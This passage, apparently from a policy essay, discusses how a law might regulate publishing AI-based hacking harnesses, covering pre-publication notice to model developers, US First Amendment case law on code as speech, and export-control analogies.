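A harness author could still write the documentation and choose good defaults, although any user can edit both. Testing costs money, so a law that required it should probably fund it or provide a public laboratory. The author could report only what users tell them. The duty to notify upstream developers whose models the author tested, before publication, would keep most of its value. Security researchers already do something similar when they find a flaw, commonly giving the vendor about 90 days to fix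 it. A developer that rents out access to its model could use a few weeks to prepare its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model could do much less.

Waisman and de Moor's case for wide access does not clearly support the volunteers, because it depends on registered users and a record of abuse, and a public download provides neither.

A law that made the volunteers get permission to publish would face a First Amendment challenge in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a Ninth Circuit panel had struck down a licensing rule for publishing encryption code, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. American judges are especially suspicious of rules that require approval before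 someone may speak. Much of a harness also consists of prompts and skills in plain English, which look even more like speech than code does.

The protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas in it. A government could defend a rule on hacking harnesses the same way. It would have to explain why the rule covered this harness and not a textbook on the same techniques, and why no milder rule would work. This would be hard to explain if a free harness nearly as good were already online.

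Selling access is easier to regulate than publishing. Under US export rules, a company may need a licence to sell certain hacking software abroad, but the rules generally don't apply to code that anyone can download. A similar division here would put the heaviest duty on the security-testing company and exempt the volunteers. This is a drawback for safety, because the volunteers' release could spread the same ability much further. A short notice period would reduce the danger somewhat and leave the volunteers free to publish all their code. They might still object to having to notify a private company, and an anonymous author in another country could ignore the rule.
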